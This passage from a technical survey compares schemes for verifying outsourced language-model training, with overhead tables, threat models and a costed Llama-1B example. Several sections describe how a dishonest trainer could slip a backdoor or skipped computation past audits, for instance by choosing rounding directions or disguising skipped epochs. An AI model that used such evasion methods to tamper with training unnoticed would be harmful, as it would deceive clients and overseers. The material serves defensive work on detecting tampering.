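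Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of determinism for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs. They used fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores a slice of the weights and fetches the other slices when it needs them.

| Tokens per sequence | Ordinary step | Deterministic step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
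| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the slowdown comes from the backward pass through attention, which takes 23 to 82% longer in deterministic mode. Matrix multiplication adds about 0.8%, and communication adds almost nothing. The slowdown roughly doubles when sequence length doubles, so it could exceed the 8.2% in training on much longer sequences until someone writes a faster attention routine.

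These percentages are much lower than those for RepOps, but the settings only make results repeatable on the same kind of machine. A verifier would need matching hardware or a way to reproduce the trainer's rounding.

Tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across GPUs, causes more difficulty. The GPUs must add up their partial results in every layer. On GPUs linked by NVIDIA's NVSwitch, the fast routine for this sum stopped being deterministic when messages exceeded 128 MB. Two deterministic alternatives had 64% and 89% less bandwidth, so transfers would take about 3 and 9 times as long, respectively.

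The effect on a whole training run is still uncertain. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say the 64% loss could add 6 to 10% to the step time, but that overlap with other computation would probably keep the effect small. Their example is a 100 MB message, which takes 0.6 milliseconds at the lower speed, but a message of that size is below the 128 MB limit and wouldn't need the slow routine. In the 405-billion-parameter model, a layer's output takes 67 MB for 2,048 tokens and 268 MB for 8,192. The penalty may therefore depend on how many tokens a group of GPUs processes at once. Splitting large messages into smaller ones might avoid the penalty, though this would need testing.

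Other ways of dividing the work caused no such problem. Pipeline parallelism, which gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers, passes results along without adding them. Sums between machines were deterministic for messages of 32 to 1,024 MB, but the test used only two machines, and a large run would use about two thousand.

### Reproducing a GPU's rounding exactly

A verifier might not need matching GPUs if it can imitate their arithmetic in software. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* describes a program that does this on an ordinary CPU. The program reproduced, bit for bit, the tested feed-forward blocks of Qwen3-4B as computed on A100, L40, L40S and H100 GPUs. For an attention block with 4,000 tokens, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. It also reproduced a full forward pass through the model's 36 layers.

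The program has to reproduce details that ordinary arithmetic standards don't cover. In 16-bit matrix multiplication, an A100 adds eight products to a running total at once. It lines them up in a 26-bit window, cuts off any bits that fall outside it and adds the rest. For functions such as exponentials, the program looks up the GPU's output in a table that covers every 32-bit input. The verifier also needs to know the GPU model, the exact weights, the software versions, the batch size and how the trainer divided the work. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of NVIDIA's CUDA software changed intermediate results by 1 to 5%.

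Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues based their estimate of 90 constraints per multiplication in the sampled proofs on a GPU that adds one product at a time and rounds to the nearest value. The A100 does neither, so a proof of its actual arithmetic could need more or fewer constraints than they estimate. They acknowledge that each GPU design needs its own rules.

The emulation results are for inference only. Training also requires a backward pass and sums across GPUs. Some routines for both use atomic additions, whose order can change from run to run. Deterministic replacements exist, but the emulator doesn't yet cover them.

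Speed would also limit the use of emulation for training. One training step of an 8-billion-parameter model on 32,768 tokens takes about $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ operations. The paper assumes that a large server CPU sustains about 16 trillion operations per second and that emulation makes the work at least ten times slower. At that rate, one step would take at least 16 minutes and a 2,000-step interval more than three weeks. Emulation seems better suited to single operators, such as the one left at the end of a Verde dispute. The referee could recompute that operator without owning the GPU, and trainers with identical GPUs could use ordinary deterministic routines instead of RepOps.

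### When small tests predict large runs

Extrapolation is safest for resource needs that follow directly from counting. For example, storing 100 sets of weights takes 100 times the space of storing one. Hashing time should also rise roughly in proportion to the data, as long as the disks and memory keep up. Arun and colleagues' timings fit this pattern.

Timing a few steps can predict how long many will take, if every step involves the same work on the same hardware. OVIG's estimate for a million steps assumes this, which is reasonable for a fixed model, batch size and sequence length. The estimate doesn't apply to full training with Adam or to several GPUs, because these change the work in each step.

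Slowdowns are harder to predict when a larger job has a different bottleneck. For RepOps on the T4, for example, matrix benchmarks poorly predicted the slowdown in training. A job too large for one GPU also adds communication between GPUs, which a single-GPU test can't measure. Before relying on a projection, researchers should measure at least three sizes with the same hardware and settings, and check whether the smaller ones predict the largest. Even then, a projection is more reliable for a model ten times larger than for one a thousand times larger.

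Evaluators need to measure error rates separately at the intended interval length and on the intended hardware. In the attacks by Su and colleagues on Qwen3-4B, a limit on weight distance looked secure with one-step intervals but failed completely with 2,000-step intervals. A test on 3,000 honest steps also can't establish how often a verifier will reject an honest run of a million steps, especially if rounding changes with the learning rate or if rare hardware faults appear only after thousands of GPU-hours.

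## Comparing schemes with different threat models

Low overhead may mean a scheme is efficient, or only that it protects against less. To tell which, a client has to know the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and whom the client trusts.

### What to know before comparing costs

Schemes differ in the deviations they cover. A complete replay with matching hashes reveals any change that affects the weights, whereas OVIG covers only changes that show up in the gradients of the opened intervals. A trainer can also deviate without breaking a scheme's rules. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a trainer that knows the auditor's GPU can predict which values the auditor will round according to the log, and can log whichever rounding directions it prefers. With $n$ such values there are $2^n$ possible models, so 20 values, about as many as in one GPT-2 step,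 give about a million. All these models come from the client's data and settings, so the trainer couldn't plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, but nobody has yet worked out how much it could achieve.

Choosing a convenient random seed is a similar loophole. In OVIG, the client closes it by publishing the seeds before the run. Zhao and colleagues' incentive-secure Proof-of-Learning derives the seed from a hash of the latest blockchain entry and the trainer's identity.

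The attacker's motive matters too. A trainer that cheats to save money will stop if it expects cheating to lose it money, but one that wants to sabotage the model may accept the loss.

Trust assumptions are hard to compare by counting the parties that must be honest. Verde needs only one honest trainer, but Arun and colleagues warn that trainers might collude, or suffer the same fault because they rent from the same data centre. Attested hardware needs no honest trainer, but Srivastava and colleagues note that clients lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. OVIG needs an honest majority on the committee and an honestly calibrated boundary.

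A client also has to know what the verifier sees. An auditor with a rounding log needs the weights, so a company that fine-tunes its own closed model for customers will accept only auditors it is willing to show the weights to.

Finally, a passed check can establish that the trainer followed the procedure, that it used certain data, that it did a certain amount of computation, or only that the model performs well. In the table, "any" attacker means that the guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's motive.

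| Scheme | Attacker | Who must be honest | What the verifier sees | What a pass establishes | What can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Learning | A forger who wants to spend less than training costs | The verifier | Weights and replayed data | The largest updates fit the record | Forgeries within the tolerance |
| Rounding logs | Any | One auditor | Data, weights and log | The trainer followed the procedure | Cheating in runs that nobody audits |
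| Verde | Any | One trainer | Data, initial model and disputed values | The result follows from the procedure | An error that all trainers share |
| OVIG | Profit-seeking | A majority of the committee | Data, initial model and opened checkpoints | The opened intervals fit the boundary | Cheating in unopened intervals |
| Incentive-secure Proof-of-Learning | Profit-seeking | Three of five verifiers | Data and weights around opened epochs | The opened epochs are correct | Cheating in a few epochs |
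| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | Any | Nobody, or whoever ran the set-up | The proof and commitments | The trainer ran the algorithm on the committed data | Bad data in the commitment |
| Zero-knowledge proof of loss | Any | Nobody, or whoever ran the set-up | The proof and test sequences | The model reaches the stated loss | Undeclared data or methods |
| Sampled proofs | Any | The device that monitors traffic | Hashes and proofs | The amount of computation, and that sampled operations are correct | A few false operations |
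| Attested hardware | Anyone who can't break the chip | The chip maker | Signed measurements | The agreed program ran | Use of a stolen signing key |

### A weaker goal at a lower cost

Zhao and colleagues require only that cheating be unprofitable, a goal they call incentive security. The trainer saves and hashes its weights after every epoch, and five verifiers then replay the same random selection of epochs. The trainer gets its payment only if all of these pass. Suppose honest training costs $M$ and the payment is $R$, with no rival trainers and no fine. A trainer that does a share $\rho$ of the epochs honestly and skips the rest expects a profit of

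$$u(\rho) = Q(\rho)\,R - \rho M,$$

where $Q(\rho)$ is the chance of passing. The scheme is incentive-secure if $u(\rho) < u(1)$ for every $\rho$ below 1.

In the experiments, training took 1,000 epochs and the payment was twice the cost of training. The table applies the formula to that setting, with 50 epochs checked and a training cost of \$100.

| Epochs skipped | Chance of passing | Expected profit |
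|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | \$100 |
| 1 | 97.5% | \$95 |
| 10 | 78% | \$56 |
| 100 | 7% | −\$75 |

A trainer that skips one epoch usually gets away with it, but it saves only 10 cents and gives up \$5 in expected payment.

The chance of passing is this high partly because of a mechanism that keeps verifiers honest. If hardly any trainers cheat, a verifier can approve everything without checking and almost always be right. Zhao and colleagues prove that rewards can't solve this as long as verifiers report only "success" or "fail". They therefore have the trainer use one of two alternative seeds in a fifth of the epochs, following a secret pattern that it commits to beforehand. Verifiers are paid for identifying the seed. A dishonest trainer can claim that an epoch it skipped was one of these. Verifiers that can't reproduce the epoch then name one of the two seeds at random, so the false claim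 succeeds half the time.

Each of the five verifiers spent 171 seconds checking 50 epochs of a 2,782-second run. The reported overhead of 6.1% covers only one verifier, so the total is about 31%. OVIG's 14.3% already includes five committee members. In a table comparing families of schemes, Zhao and colleagues list an overhead of at most 0.1 times the computation for their own and at least 1,000 times for zero-knowledge proofs. The kind of security appears next to each figure, but the 0.1 counts only one verifier.

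Their theorems imply that checking 31 epochs would be enough in this setting to make honesty the most profitable choice, or two with a fine equal to the payment. To have a 99% chance of catching a trainer that skips ten epochs, the verifiers would have to check about 740 epochs.

The saving disappears if the trainer has something else to gain. In the example above, an outside benefit of about \$5 (2.5% of the payment) makes it worthwhile to cheat by altering a single epoch. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give a bound that holds whatever the trainer's motive. With 50 checks, a trainer that cheats in more than 184 of the 1,000 epochs has at most a 1% chance of getting past one verifier. To limit the damage from fewer bad epochs, they suggest looking for unusually large weight updates, but leave the details to future work.

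### What a deposit can deter

In OVIG, the trainer also puts down a deposit. Let $p$ be the chance that the audit catches a dishonest trainer, $h$ the chance that it rejects an honest one, and $D$ the part of the deposit that a rejected trainer loses. An honest trainer expects to earn $(1-h)R - hD$ minus the cost of training. If cheating saves computation worth $S$ and brings a private gain $V$ when the model passes, honesty pays better when

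$$(p-h)(R+D) > S + (1-p)V.$$

The left side is a cheat's expected extra loss, and the right side is its expected gain. A larger deposit can satisfy the condition whenever $p$ is greater than $h$.

Su and colleagues list the deposits needed for their modelled run, such as \$493 for a 5% audit with 2,000-step intervals. Each deposit equals the committee's cost plus about \$24.34 divided by the audit fraction. The whole run costs about \$23 at the rental price their tables imply. The deposits therefore seem to cover what a trainer would save by skipping nearly all the computation, but little private gain beyond that.

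Suppose the payment is \$50 and the trainer plants a backdoor in one of the 500 intervals, saving no computation. The committee opens that interval 5% of the time, and Su and colleagues assume that $h$ is 0.5%. The left side is $0.045 \times \$543$, or about \$24, so the trainer benefits from cheating if it values the backdoor at more than about \$26. The deposit is much larger than that, but the trainer loses it only 5% of the time. Even if the chance of detection were 50%, cheating would be worthwhile for a gain larger than the payment and deposit together.

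Deterring a trainer that would gain \$100,000 from the backdoor would take a deposit of about \$2.1 million. No honest trainer would accept those terms, because with a 0.5% chance of wrongful rejection, it would expect to lose more than \$10,000 on a job that pays \$50. The client could instead have the committee open 95% of the intervals, which would reduce the necessary deposit to about \$5,200 but require far more computation.

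The client also has to guess the trainer's private gain, since the trainer has no reason to disclose it. No deposit is large enough to deter someone who wants to do harm however much money they lose, so the client then has to rely on detection alone.

### Rounding logs compared with zero-knowledge proofs

Srivastava and colleagues repeated the logistic regression job for which Garg and colleagues had built a proof. Training and auditing one pass through the data with a rounding log took 7 seconds and 106 KB, compared with 72 seconds and 350 MB for the proof. For the image classifier VGG-11, Srivastava and colleagues compared 6 seconds per step with Kaizen's 22 minutes, which is 220 times as long. Kaizen's later time of 15 minutes is 150 times as long.

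These comparisons are good evidence that replay takes much less computation than a proof when the client has a trusted auditor. The difference for logistic regression is probably larger than it looks, because the 72 seconds exclude the proof's offline phase. Srivastava and colleagues therefore treat that time as a lower bound.

However, the comparisons don't show that rounding logs are better for a client that has no such auditor or can't reveal its data. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that Garg and colleagues' proof needs no trusted third party and doesn't leak the client's data. In effect, part of the proof's extra computation provides privacy and independence from an auditor.

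The storage figures also leave out the training data. The auditor needs all 262,144 records, which take about 1.07 GB at 1,024 features per record and four bytes per value. A verifier of the proof never receives them. If we count everything each party has to download, the proof is about a third the size of the auditor's download.

The number of verifiers can also change how the schemes compare. Anyone can check a finished Kaizen proof in about 0.13 seconds, but each new auditor has to replay the run. If an audit takes 3 to 6 seconds per step, 150 to 300 independent audits take as much time as one 15-minute proof, ignoring differences in hardware. A proof might therefore be worthwhile for a model with thousands of sceptical users, even if it would be wasteful for one client.

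### RepOps compared with rounding logs

Arun and colleagues compare a 1.6-fold slowdown for Verde with a 1.2- to 1.4-fold slowdown for rounding logs, but the figures come from different models and baselines. The schemes also check different numbers of runs. Verde needs a second trainer for every job, whereas a client with a rounding log calls in an auditor only if it becomes suspicious.

If every run has a second party, the published totals are 3.3 times the baseline for Llama-1B with two trainers and 3.1 times for GPT-2 with a trainer and an auditor. The apparent advantage of rounding logs nearly disappears, although the models and baselines still differ. The published comparison therefore shows only that each method slowed one trainer by less than a factor of two in the chosen test, not which method protects a client with less overhead.

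A fairer test would compare the arithmetic and the protocols separately. RepOps and rounding logs both produce bitwise identical results, and a client could in principle combine either with refereed delegation or an audit. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that two competing providers could audit each other, which is close to Verde's approach. One would time RepOps and rounding logs under the same two-party protocol, and compare the protocols using the same arithmetic.

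### OVIG compared with other methods

In their targeted attacks, Su and colleagues used three other methods only to limit how hard the attacker could push. On Qwen3-4B with one-step intervals, OVIG's boundary allowed a push about a hundred times weaker than the limit on weight distance did, though the attack failed under both. This is evidence that OVIG's gradient percentiles constrain this attack more tightly than the other three rules do.

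The test is weaker evidence about complete systems, which Su and colleagues say they did not try to reproduce. Proof-of-Learning, for example, also decides which intervals to replay, and the test did not include this step. One of the other rules looks for signs that the model has learned the declared examples. The attacker trained on those examples and only added a push of its own, so it is not surprising that it usually passed. Such a rule might still catch a trainer that replaced the data.

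The rules also used different thresholds for accepting training as honest. The rule that compares a model with six honest copies used a 1% significance level. OVIG's boundary had a safety factor of three and rejected 0.055% of honest intervals on average in separate tests. Su and colleagues don't report false rejection rates for the other rules. Stricter thresholds might have stopped more attacks, but with more false rejections.

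Su and colleagues calculated that rounding logs have 4.75 times OVIG's computing overhead and need 1,149 times its storage. If the first factor applies to OVIG's 14.3% overhead, rounding logs would have an overhead of 68%. That is less than one complete replay would take at normal speed, and the paper doesn't itemise the figure, so it is unclear how much auditing it includes.

The storage factor of 1,149 depends heavily on how much of the model is trained, which in this job is less than 1%. A rounding log has to cover the computation through the whole model, but OVIG's checkpoints contain only the trained weights. Training the full model with Adam would increase OVIG's storage about 480-fold. If the 1,149 figure refers to 2,000-step intervals, the factor would fall to about 2.4, or about 5 if logging the complete backward pass doubled the log. The calculation therefore supports a large storage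 advantage for OVIG only when fine-tuning a small part of a model.

### Comparing at equal security

Su and colleagues have a sensible rule for choosing OVIG's interval length. The client first sets the highest false rejection rate and the strongest attack it is willing to accept, then picks the longest interval that stays within both limits. Evaluators could compare different schemes in the same order. They would list the deviations that matter, the acceptable error rates, the parties the client trusts and what those parties may see. After dropping any scheme that needs more trust or access, they would tune each remaining one to solve

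$$\min_{\theta}\; C(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\theta) \le f_{\max} \quad \text{and} \quad m_j(\theta) \le m_{\max} \text{ for every deviation } j.$$

Here $\theta$ is the scheme's settings, such as its audit fraction and number of verifiers. $C$ is the cost, $f$ is the false rejection rate for a whole run, and $m_j$ is the miss rate for deviation $j$. Cost can be measured in computing time, storage or money, as long as the measure is the same for every scheme.

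If a client wants a 95% chance of catching a trainer that tampers with 10 of 500 intervals, the sampling formula requires OVIG's committee to open 129 intervals instead of 25, which raises the overhead from 14.3% to about 73%. If the client wants every interval protected, the committee has to open all 500, and the overhead is about 280%. One complete audit with a rounding log added 146% for ResNet-50 and 206% for GPT-2, so the log appears to add less overhead at full coverage.

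But this compares a committee of five with a single auditor. A client that would trust one auditor might also trust one verifier in OVIG. The overhead for full coverage would then be about 56%, or about 100% if replay is no faster than training, and OVIG would again appear to have the lower overhead. These figures come from different models and baselines, so they aren't enough to determine which scheme is better, but they show how much the result depends on which parties the client trusts.

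Some differences between schemes' assumptions remain whatever settings evaluators choose. OVIG is unsuitable for confidential data at any audit fraction, and attested hardware requires trust in the chip maker however much is proven. Evaluators should put schemes that differ in these ways in separate groups. Within each group, they can drop a scheme if another does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one, and report the rest.

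Comparing schemes only works if the measures include detection. With a 5% audit, OVIG's one-step intervals take 16.5 times the baseline computing time and 90.6 TiB of storage, compared with 1.14 times and 46.5 GiB for 2,000-step intervals. The targeted attacks failed with both, so these results alone favor the longer intervals, even though shorter ones can detect brief tampering far more often. Suppose a trainer tampers with 100 consecutive steps, strongly enough that the committee would notice in any interval it opened. With one-step intervals, the committee has a 5% chance of checking each of those steps, and a 99.4% chance of checking at least one and catching the trainer. With 2,000-step intervals, the 100 steps usually fall within one interval, so the chance is about 5%. A client worried about short attacks might have good reason to pay for shorter intervals.

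### Whether users need a single ranking

A list of schemes that no other scheme beats may not help a client much, because the client has to choose one. With half a dozen measures, nearly every scheme is best at something, so the list could include almost all of them.

Ranking schemes by a weighted score would let low overhead make up for missing protection. A scheme that accepted every run unchecked would catch no cheating, yet it would get the best possible score for overhead, storage, effect on the model, false rejections of honest training and time to a verdict. Each client can instead set minimum security requirements and rank the schemes that meet them by overhead and storage.

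A client that can put a price on errors can rank schemes by their expected cost,

$$C + f A + \pi m H,$$

where $A$ is the loss from rejecting an honest run, $\pi$ the probability that the trainer cheats, and $H$ the harm from cheating that goes unnoticed. For OVIG's modelled run, the 5% audit costs about \$3 and a complete audit about \$64. If there is a 1% chance that the trainer tampers with one interval, and false rejections cost nothing, the complete audit becomes the better choice once the harm exceeds about \$6,400.

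Nobody can measure $\pi$ well, and it depends on how likely the trainer is to get caught. One such ranking published for everyone would therefore seem more precise than it is. Evaluators could more usefully publish rankings for a few typical clients, such as one that worries only about overbilling and one that worries about backdoors, and state the assumed harm and trusted parties for each.

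## One training job costed under several schemes

Suppose a client hires a trainer to train Llama-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on one 40 GB A100 GPU. The job uses 32-bit arithmetic and the Adam optimizer and runs for a million steps, each on eight sequences of 512 tokens. At 3.6 seconds per step, the baseline run takes 1,000 GPU-hours and costs \$2,000 at \$2 per hour. The trainer saves a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, which divides the run into 500 intervals of two hours each. The model, GPU and number format match one of the RepOps tests, so the 67% slowdown from that test applies.

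The client might have either of two requirements. Requirement A is to have a 99% chance of catching a trainer that tampers with 10% of the intervals, perhaps to save computing time. Requirement B is to have a 95% chance of catching a trainer that tampers with a single interval, which could be enough to plant a backdoor.

By the sampling formula, random replay must open 42 intervals for A and 475 for B. For now, the calculation assumes that replaying an interval takes as long as training it, that there are no fixed costs, and that verifiers recognise any tampering in the intervals they open. With five verifiers each replaying the required number of intervals, the total is $1 + 5 \times 42/500 = 1.42$ times the baseline for A and $1 + 5 \times 475/500 = 5.75$ times for B.

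In refereed delegation, two trainers each run the whole job with RepOps, for a total of $2 \times 1.67 = 3.34$ times the baseline. As long as one trainer is honest, comparing their hashes covers every step, so the total is the same for both requirements. Sampled replay takes less than half as much computing as refereed delegation for requirement A, but 72% more for requirement B.

With only one verifier, sampled replay takes 1.08 times the baseline compute for A and 1.95 times for B, which is less than using two trainers for either job. But the client then depends entirely on that verifier, whereas in a committee of five, two members can be lazy, bribed or mistaken without changing the verdict. A committee needs at least three members to outvote a bad one, which raises the totals to 1.25 and 3.85 times the baseline, so sampled replay again takes more compute than two trainers for B. With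 a single verifier, the client avoids trusting another party only if it does the replay itself, which takes 84 GPU-hours for A and 950 for B.

### Adding attested hardware and cryptographic proofs

| Scheme | Requirement A | Requirement B | Who must be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled replay, five verifiers | 1.42× | 5.75× | Three of the five |
| Sampled replay, one verifier | 1.08× | 1.95× | The verifier |
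| Two trainers with RepOps | 3.34× | 3.34× | One of the two |
| Attested hardware | 1.10–1.13× | 1.10–1.13× | The chip maker |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | About 620× | About 620× | Nobody, or whoever ran the set-up |

Attested hardware has the lowest total for B because it covers the whole run without any replay. The 10 to 13% slowdown is Confidential.ai's measurement on eight B200 GPUs, so using it changes the baseline to a 16-bit run on newer hardware. Most of that slowdown came from traffic between GPUs, which a job on one GPU doesn't have, so the true figure could be lower. The measurement leaves out attestation and start-up. Other published figures are even less suitable. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) cites 1.05 to 2.13 times the baseline for trusted hardware, but those tests ran finished image classifiers rather than training models.

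The figure for proofs is a rough extrapolation. Liao and colleagues' system took 278 seconds to commit to and prove one LoRA step with one example on a 3-billion-parameter model. If the time grows in proportion to the number of examples, a step with eight examples would take about 37 minutes, and a million such steps would take about 618,000 GPU-hours. Llama-1B's smaller size should reduce the time, but full training should increase it because it updates far more weights than LoRA. Proving only 42 random intervals would lower the total for A to about 53 times the baseline. The proof also requires fixed-point arithmetic, so the client might get a less accurate model. In return, the client doesn't have to trust a verifier or share its data with one.

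A proof of the finished model's loss would add far less to the baseline. At the speeds that Liang and colleagues estimated for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, proving the loss on 1,000 sequences would add less than 2%. But the proof would meet neither requirement, because it doesn't cover the training steps.

### What decides the ranking

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

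| Assumption changed | Five verifiers, A | Five verifiers, B | Two trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.42× | 5.75× | 3.34× |
| Replay takes 0.56 times as long as training | 1.24× | 3.66× | 3.34× |
| Replay takes 1.17 times as long as training | 1.49× | 6.56× | 3.34× |
| Calibration takes 110 GPU-hours | 1.53× | 5.86× | 3.34× |
| T4 GPU instead of A100 | 1.42× | 5.75× | 9.48× |

Su and colleagues' overhead figures for OVIG imply the replay time of 0.56. The 1.17 comes from *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), where fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA for 100 steps took 363 seconds. The auditor took 145 seconds to replay 34 steps, including the time to load the model and check the records. Timed separately, the replay itself took 3.5 to 3.6 seconds per step, about the same as training. Loading and checking would account for very little of the time needed to replay a 2,000-step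 interval, so it is reasonable to assume that replay takes about as long as training.

Neither value changes the ranking. For B, five verifiers would beat two trainers only if replay took less than half as long as training. For A, they would keep their advantage until replay took more than five times as long as training.

Calibration matters even less here. Calibrating as Su and colleagues suggest, with five intervals and ten GPU types, takes about 110 GPU-hours if all the types are equally fast. Sampled replay would use more compute than the alternative for A only if calibration took more than 1,900 GPU-hours. With one verifier, however, calibration raises the overhead for A from 8% to 19%.

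The GPU type changes the ranking. RepOps slowed Llama-1B by 374% on a T4, which raises the total for two trainers to 9.48 times the baseline, so sampled replay has the lower total for B as well. The two totals are equal at a slowdown of about 188%. A 16-bit baseline can have a similar effect, because RepOps would still need 32 bits, while a scheme with a tolerance could use the faster format and keep its total of 5.75.

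If both trainers use the same type of GPU and the same software, they can replace RepOps with ordinary deterministic routines. Xia and colleagues measured an 18.4% slowdown with such routines for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on sequences of 512 tokens, including the time for hashing and saving records. Two trainers would then take 2.37 times the baseline, compared with 1.42 for sampled replay under A. Better software could not bring this below 1.42, because two trainers always take at least twice the baseline. The ranking for B depends mainly on how many verifiers the client needs and how much producing identical bits slows the trainers.

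Missed tampering and false rejections could also affect the choice. If verifiers miss more than 5% of tampered intervals, they can't meet requirement B even by opening all 500. The more intervals they open, the more often they reject honest runs. At OVIG's average false rejection rate of 0.055% per interval, and assuming independent failures, a verifier that opens 42 intervals rejects 2.3% of honest runs, while one that opens 475 rejects 23%.

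### Choosing intervals that look suspicious

Xia and colleagues tried to reduce the number of checks by concentrating them on unusual steps. Their trainer commits to a record of every step, including the loss and the size of the weight update. The auditor scores each step by how far its change in loss and its update size are from their medians. It then picks steps to replay at random, taking about 80% of them from the highest-scoring 15% and the rest from the other steps. The auditor uses the scores only to choose which steps to replay, and doesn't count a high score as evidence of cheating, because the trainer could have reported false values.

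They tested this on 100-step runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, aiming for a 90% chance of selecting a tampered step.

| Tampering | Random checks | Guided checks | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled in 5 steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate quadrupled in 10 steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| 5 updates skipped | 37 | 46 | +38% |

None of the skipped updates ranked among the top 15%, so most of the guided checks were wasted. Xia and colleagues also used the known positions of the tampered steps to work out how many checks were needed, which a client couldn't do. In the first row, the number of checks fell by 68% but the time fell by only 49%. To check one step, the auditor must start from the last checkpoint before it and may have to replay several earlier steps, so the number of checks doesn't determine the computing time.

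For the Llama-1B job, guided selection might reduce the work needed to meet A if the client knows what kind of tampering to expect. It isn't a safe way to meet B, because a trainer that tampers with one interval could try to make its records look ordinary.

### A reporting sheet

The sheet below uses the same job to show how papers might report their results. It covers two of the schemes under the original assumptions.

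| | Sampled replay, five verifiers | Two trainers with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Llama-1B, all weights, Adam, 1 million steps of 4,096 tokens, 500 intervals | Same |
| Baseline | 1,000 hours on one A100 (40 GB), 32-bit PyTorch | Same |
| Each trainer's computing time | 1,000 GPU-hours, plus about 20 minutes of hashing | 1,670 GPU-hours |
| Each verifier's computing time | A: 84 GPU-hours. B: 950 GPU-hours | One operator, only in a dispute |
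| Storage and transfer | 6 TB kept. A: about 1 TB sent to each verifier. B: 6 TB | 240 GB kept by each trainer, with 20 checkpoints |
| Model quality | Unchanged | Different rounding, effect on accuracy unknown |
| False rejection rate per run | A: 2.3%. B: 23% (for one verifier) | 3–28% chance that a hardware fault makes honest trainers disagree |
| Miss rate per run | A: 1%. B: 5% | Zero if one trainer is honest |
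| Time to verdict after training | A: 3.5 days. B: 40 days (one GPU per verifier) | Immediate, or about 4 days with a dispute |
| Largest tested scale | 4 billion parameters, with 25 million trained (about 1 billion in one test of honest runs) | 8 billion parameters with LoRA, or 1 billion with all weights trained, slowdown only |
| Trusted parties | Three verifiers and whoever set the tolerance | One trainer |
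| Exclusions | Calibration, downloads, hardware faults | Disputes, hashing |
| Measured | False rejections per interval, hashing time | Slowdown of 67%, hashing time |
| Estimated | Everything else | Everything else |

A paper could easily leave out some of these entries. With RepOps, the verdict can be immediate, but the client waits 70 days for the model instead of 42 because training is slower. The range for hardware faults comes from applying the silent error rates cited by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues to the two trainers' 3,340 GPU-hours. After such a fault, the referee would reject an honest trainer, but the client would still get the other trainer's correct model.

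Separating measured from estimated figures also shows that little of the comparison rests on a complete test. Nobody has timed either scheme on this job, and the total of 5.75 comes from a sampling formula and an assumed replay speed. The sheet should always name the requirement, because the same scheme on the same job can have an overhead of 42% or 475% depending on what is required.

### What a shared benchmark could borrow

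MLPerf Training, a set of speed tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a computer system takes to train a given model on a given dataset to a target quality. Testing verification schemes on these fixed tasks would remove many of the differences that make their published overheads hard to compare, such as one paper using a small GPT-2 and another a billion-parameter Llama. Any loss of accuracy would show up as extra time, because a trainer whose arithmetic slows learning needs more steps to reach the target quality.

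MLPerf participants also run each training test several times, drop the fastest and slowest results and average the rest. Fursin (2024) notes in *Enabling more efficient and cost-effective AI/ML systems with Collective Mind, virtualized MLOps* that running time and energy use vary widely and that reproducing such experiments can take weeks or months. He developed shared scripts for MLPerf's inference tests, which measure trained models. In one round, volunteers used them to submit 12,217 of the 13,351 results. Similar scripts would let outsiders repeat a verification test on their own GPUs.

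Tests of zero-knowledge systems offer a good format for reporting resource use. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* runs different proof protocols through one common program and lists the proving time, verification time, proof size and overhead for each. It also tests a model at increasing circuit sizes, which shows how these quantities grow. Each proof covers a single use of a finished model, so a version for training would also have to report commitments, peak memory and the time for a whole run.

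Neither kind of benchmark measures how well a verifier catches a dishonest trainer. MLPerf measures speed, and tests of proof systems rely on mathematical arguments to show that a false proof will almost never pass. A benchmark for training verification would also need honest runs on different GPUs, tampered runs where the verifiers aren't told which steps were altered, and attackers who know each scheme's rules. It should include several kinds of tampering, because the choice can change the ranking. Based on Xia and colleagues' tests, guided selection would have come first in a benchmark that only changed learning rates and last in one that only skipped updates.

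Resource use should be measured in audits of honest runs. In the 7-billion-parameter test, the auditor found a false record at the eighth of ten checks and stopped, so its 145 seconds understate the time for a complete audit. Xia and colleagues avoided this in their comparison of resource use by completing every audit on the same honest run. A benchmark could do the same with several runs to measure how much the results depend on the random seed.

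It is unclear whether a shared benchmark of this kind exists as of late 2026. The closest candidate is a public leaderboard that Liu and Sharma launched with *Training Witnesses*, but it ranks training runs rather than the schemes that verify them. Researchers can submit runs certified by the *Training Witnesses* system and compare training methods with more confidence that nobody used undeclared data.

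Liu and Sharma report that their system increases training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11% for a 2-billion-parameter model. Those figures can't simply go into the tables above, because the chance of catching a bad update depends on how many updates the system replays. To have a 95% chance of catching a single bad update by replay alone, the system would have to replay 95% of all updates.

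### How much overhead is acceptable

For outsourced fine-tuning, Su and colleagues consider it practical to audit 5 or 10% of a run, which adds an overhead of 14.3 or 28.4% in their model. Arun and colleagues call their overheads practical even though the total can approach ten times the baseline. Both opinions come from people who design such schemes, and a client would compare the overhead with what it could lose.

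For the Llama-1B job, requirement A adds \$168 to the cost with one verifier and \$840 with five. If the client sees a 10% chance of paying \$2,000 for a useless model, its expected loss is \$200, which justifies one verifier but not five. Requirement B adds \$9,500 with five verifiers or \$4,680 with two trainers. Either could be worthwhile for a client that sees a 1% chance of a backdoor causing \$2 million in damage.

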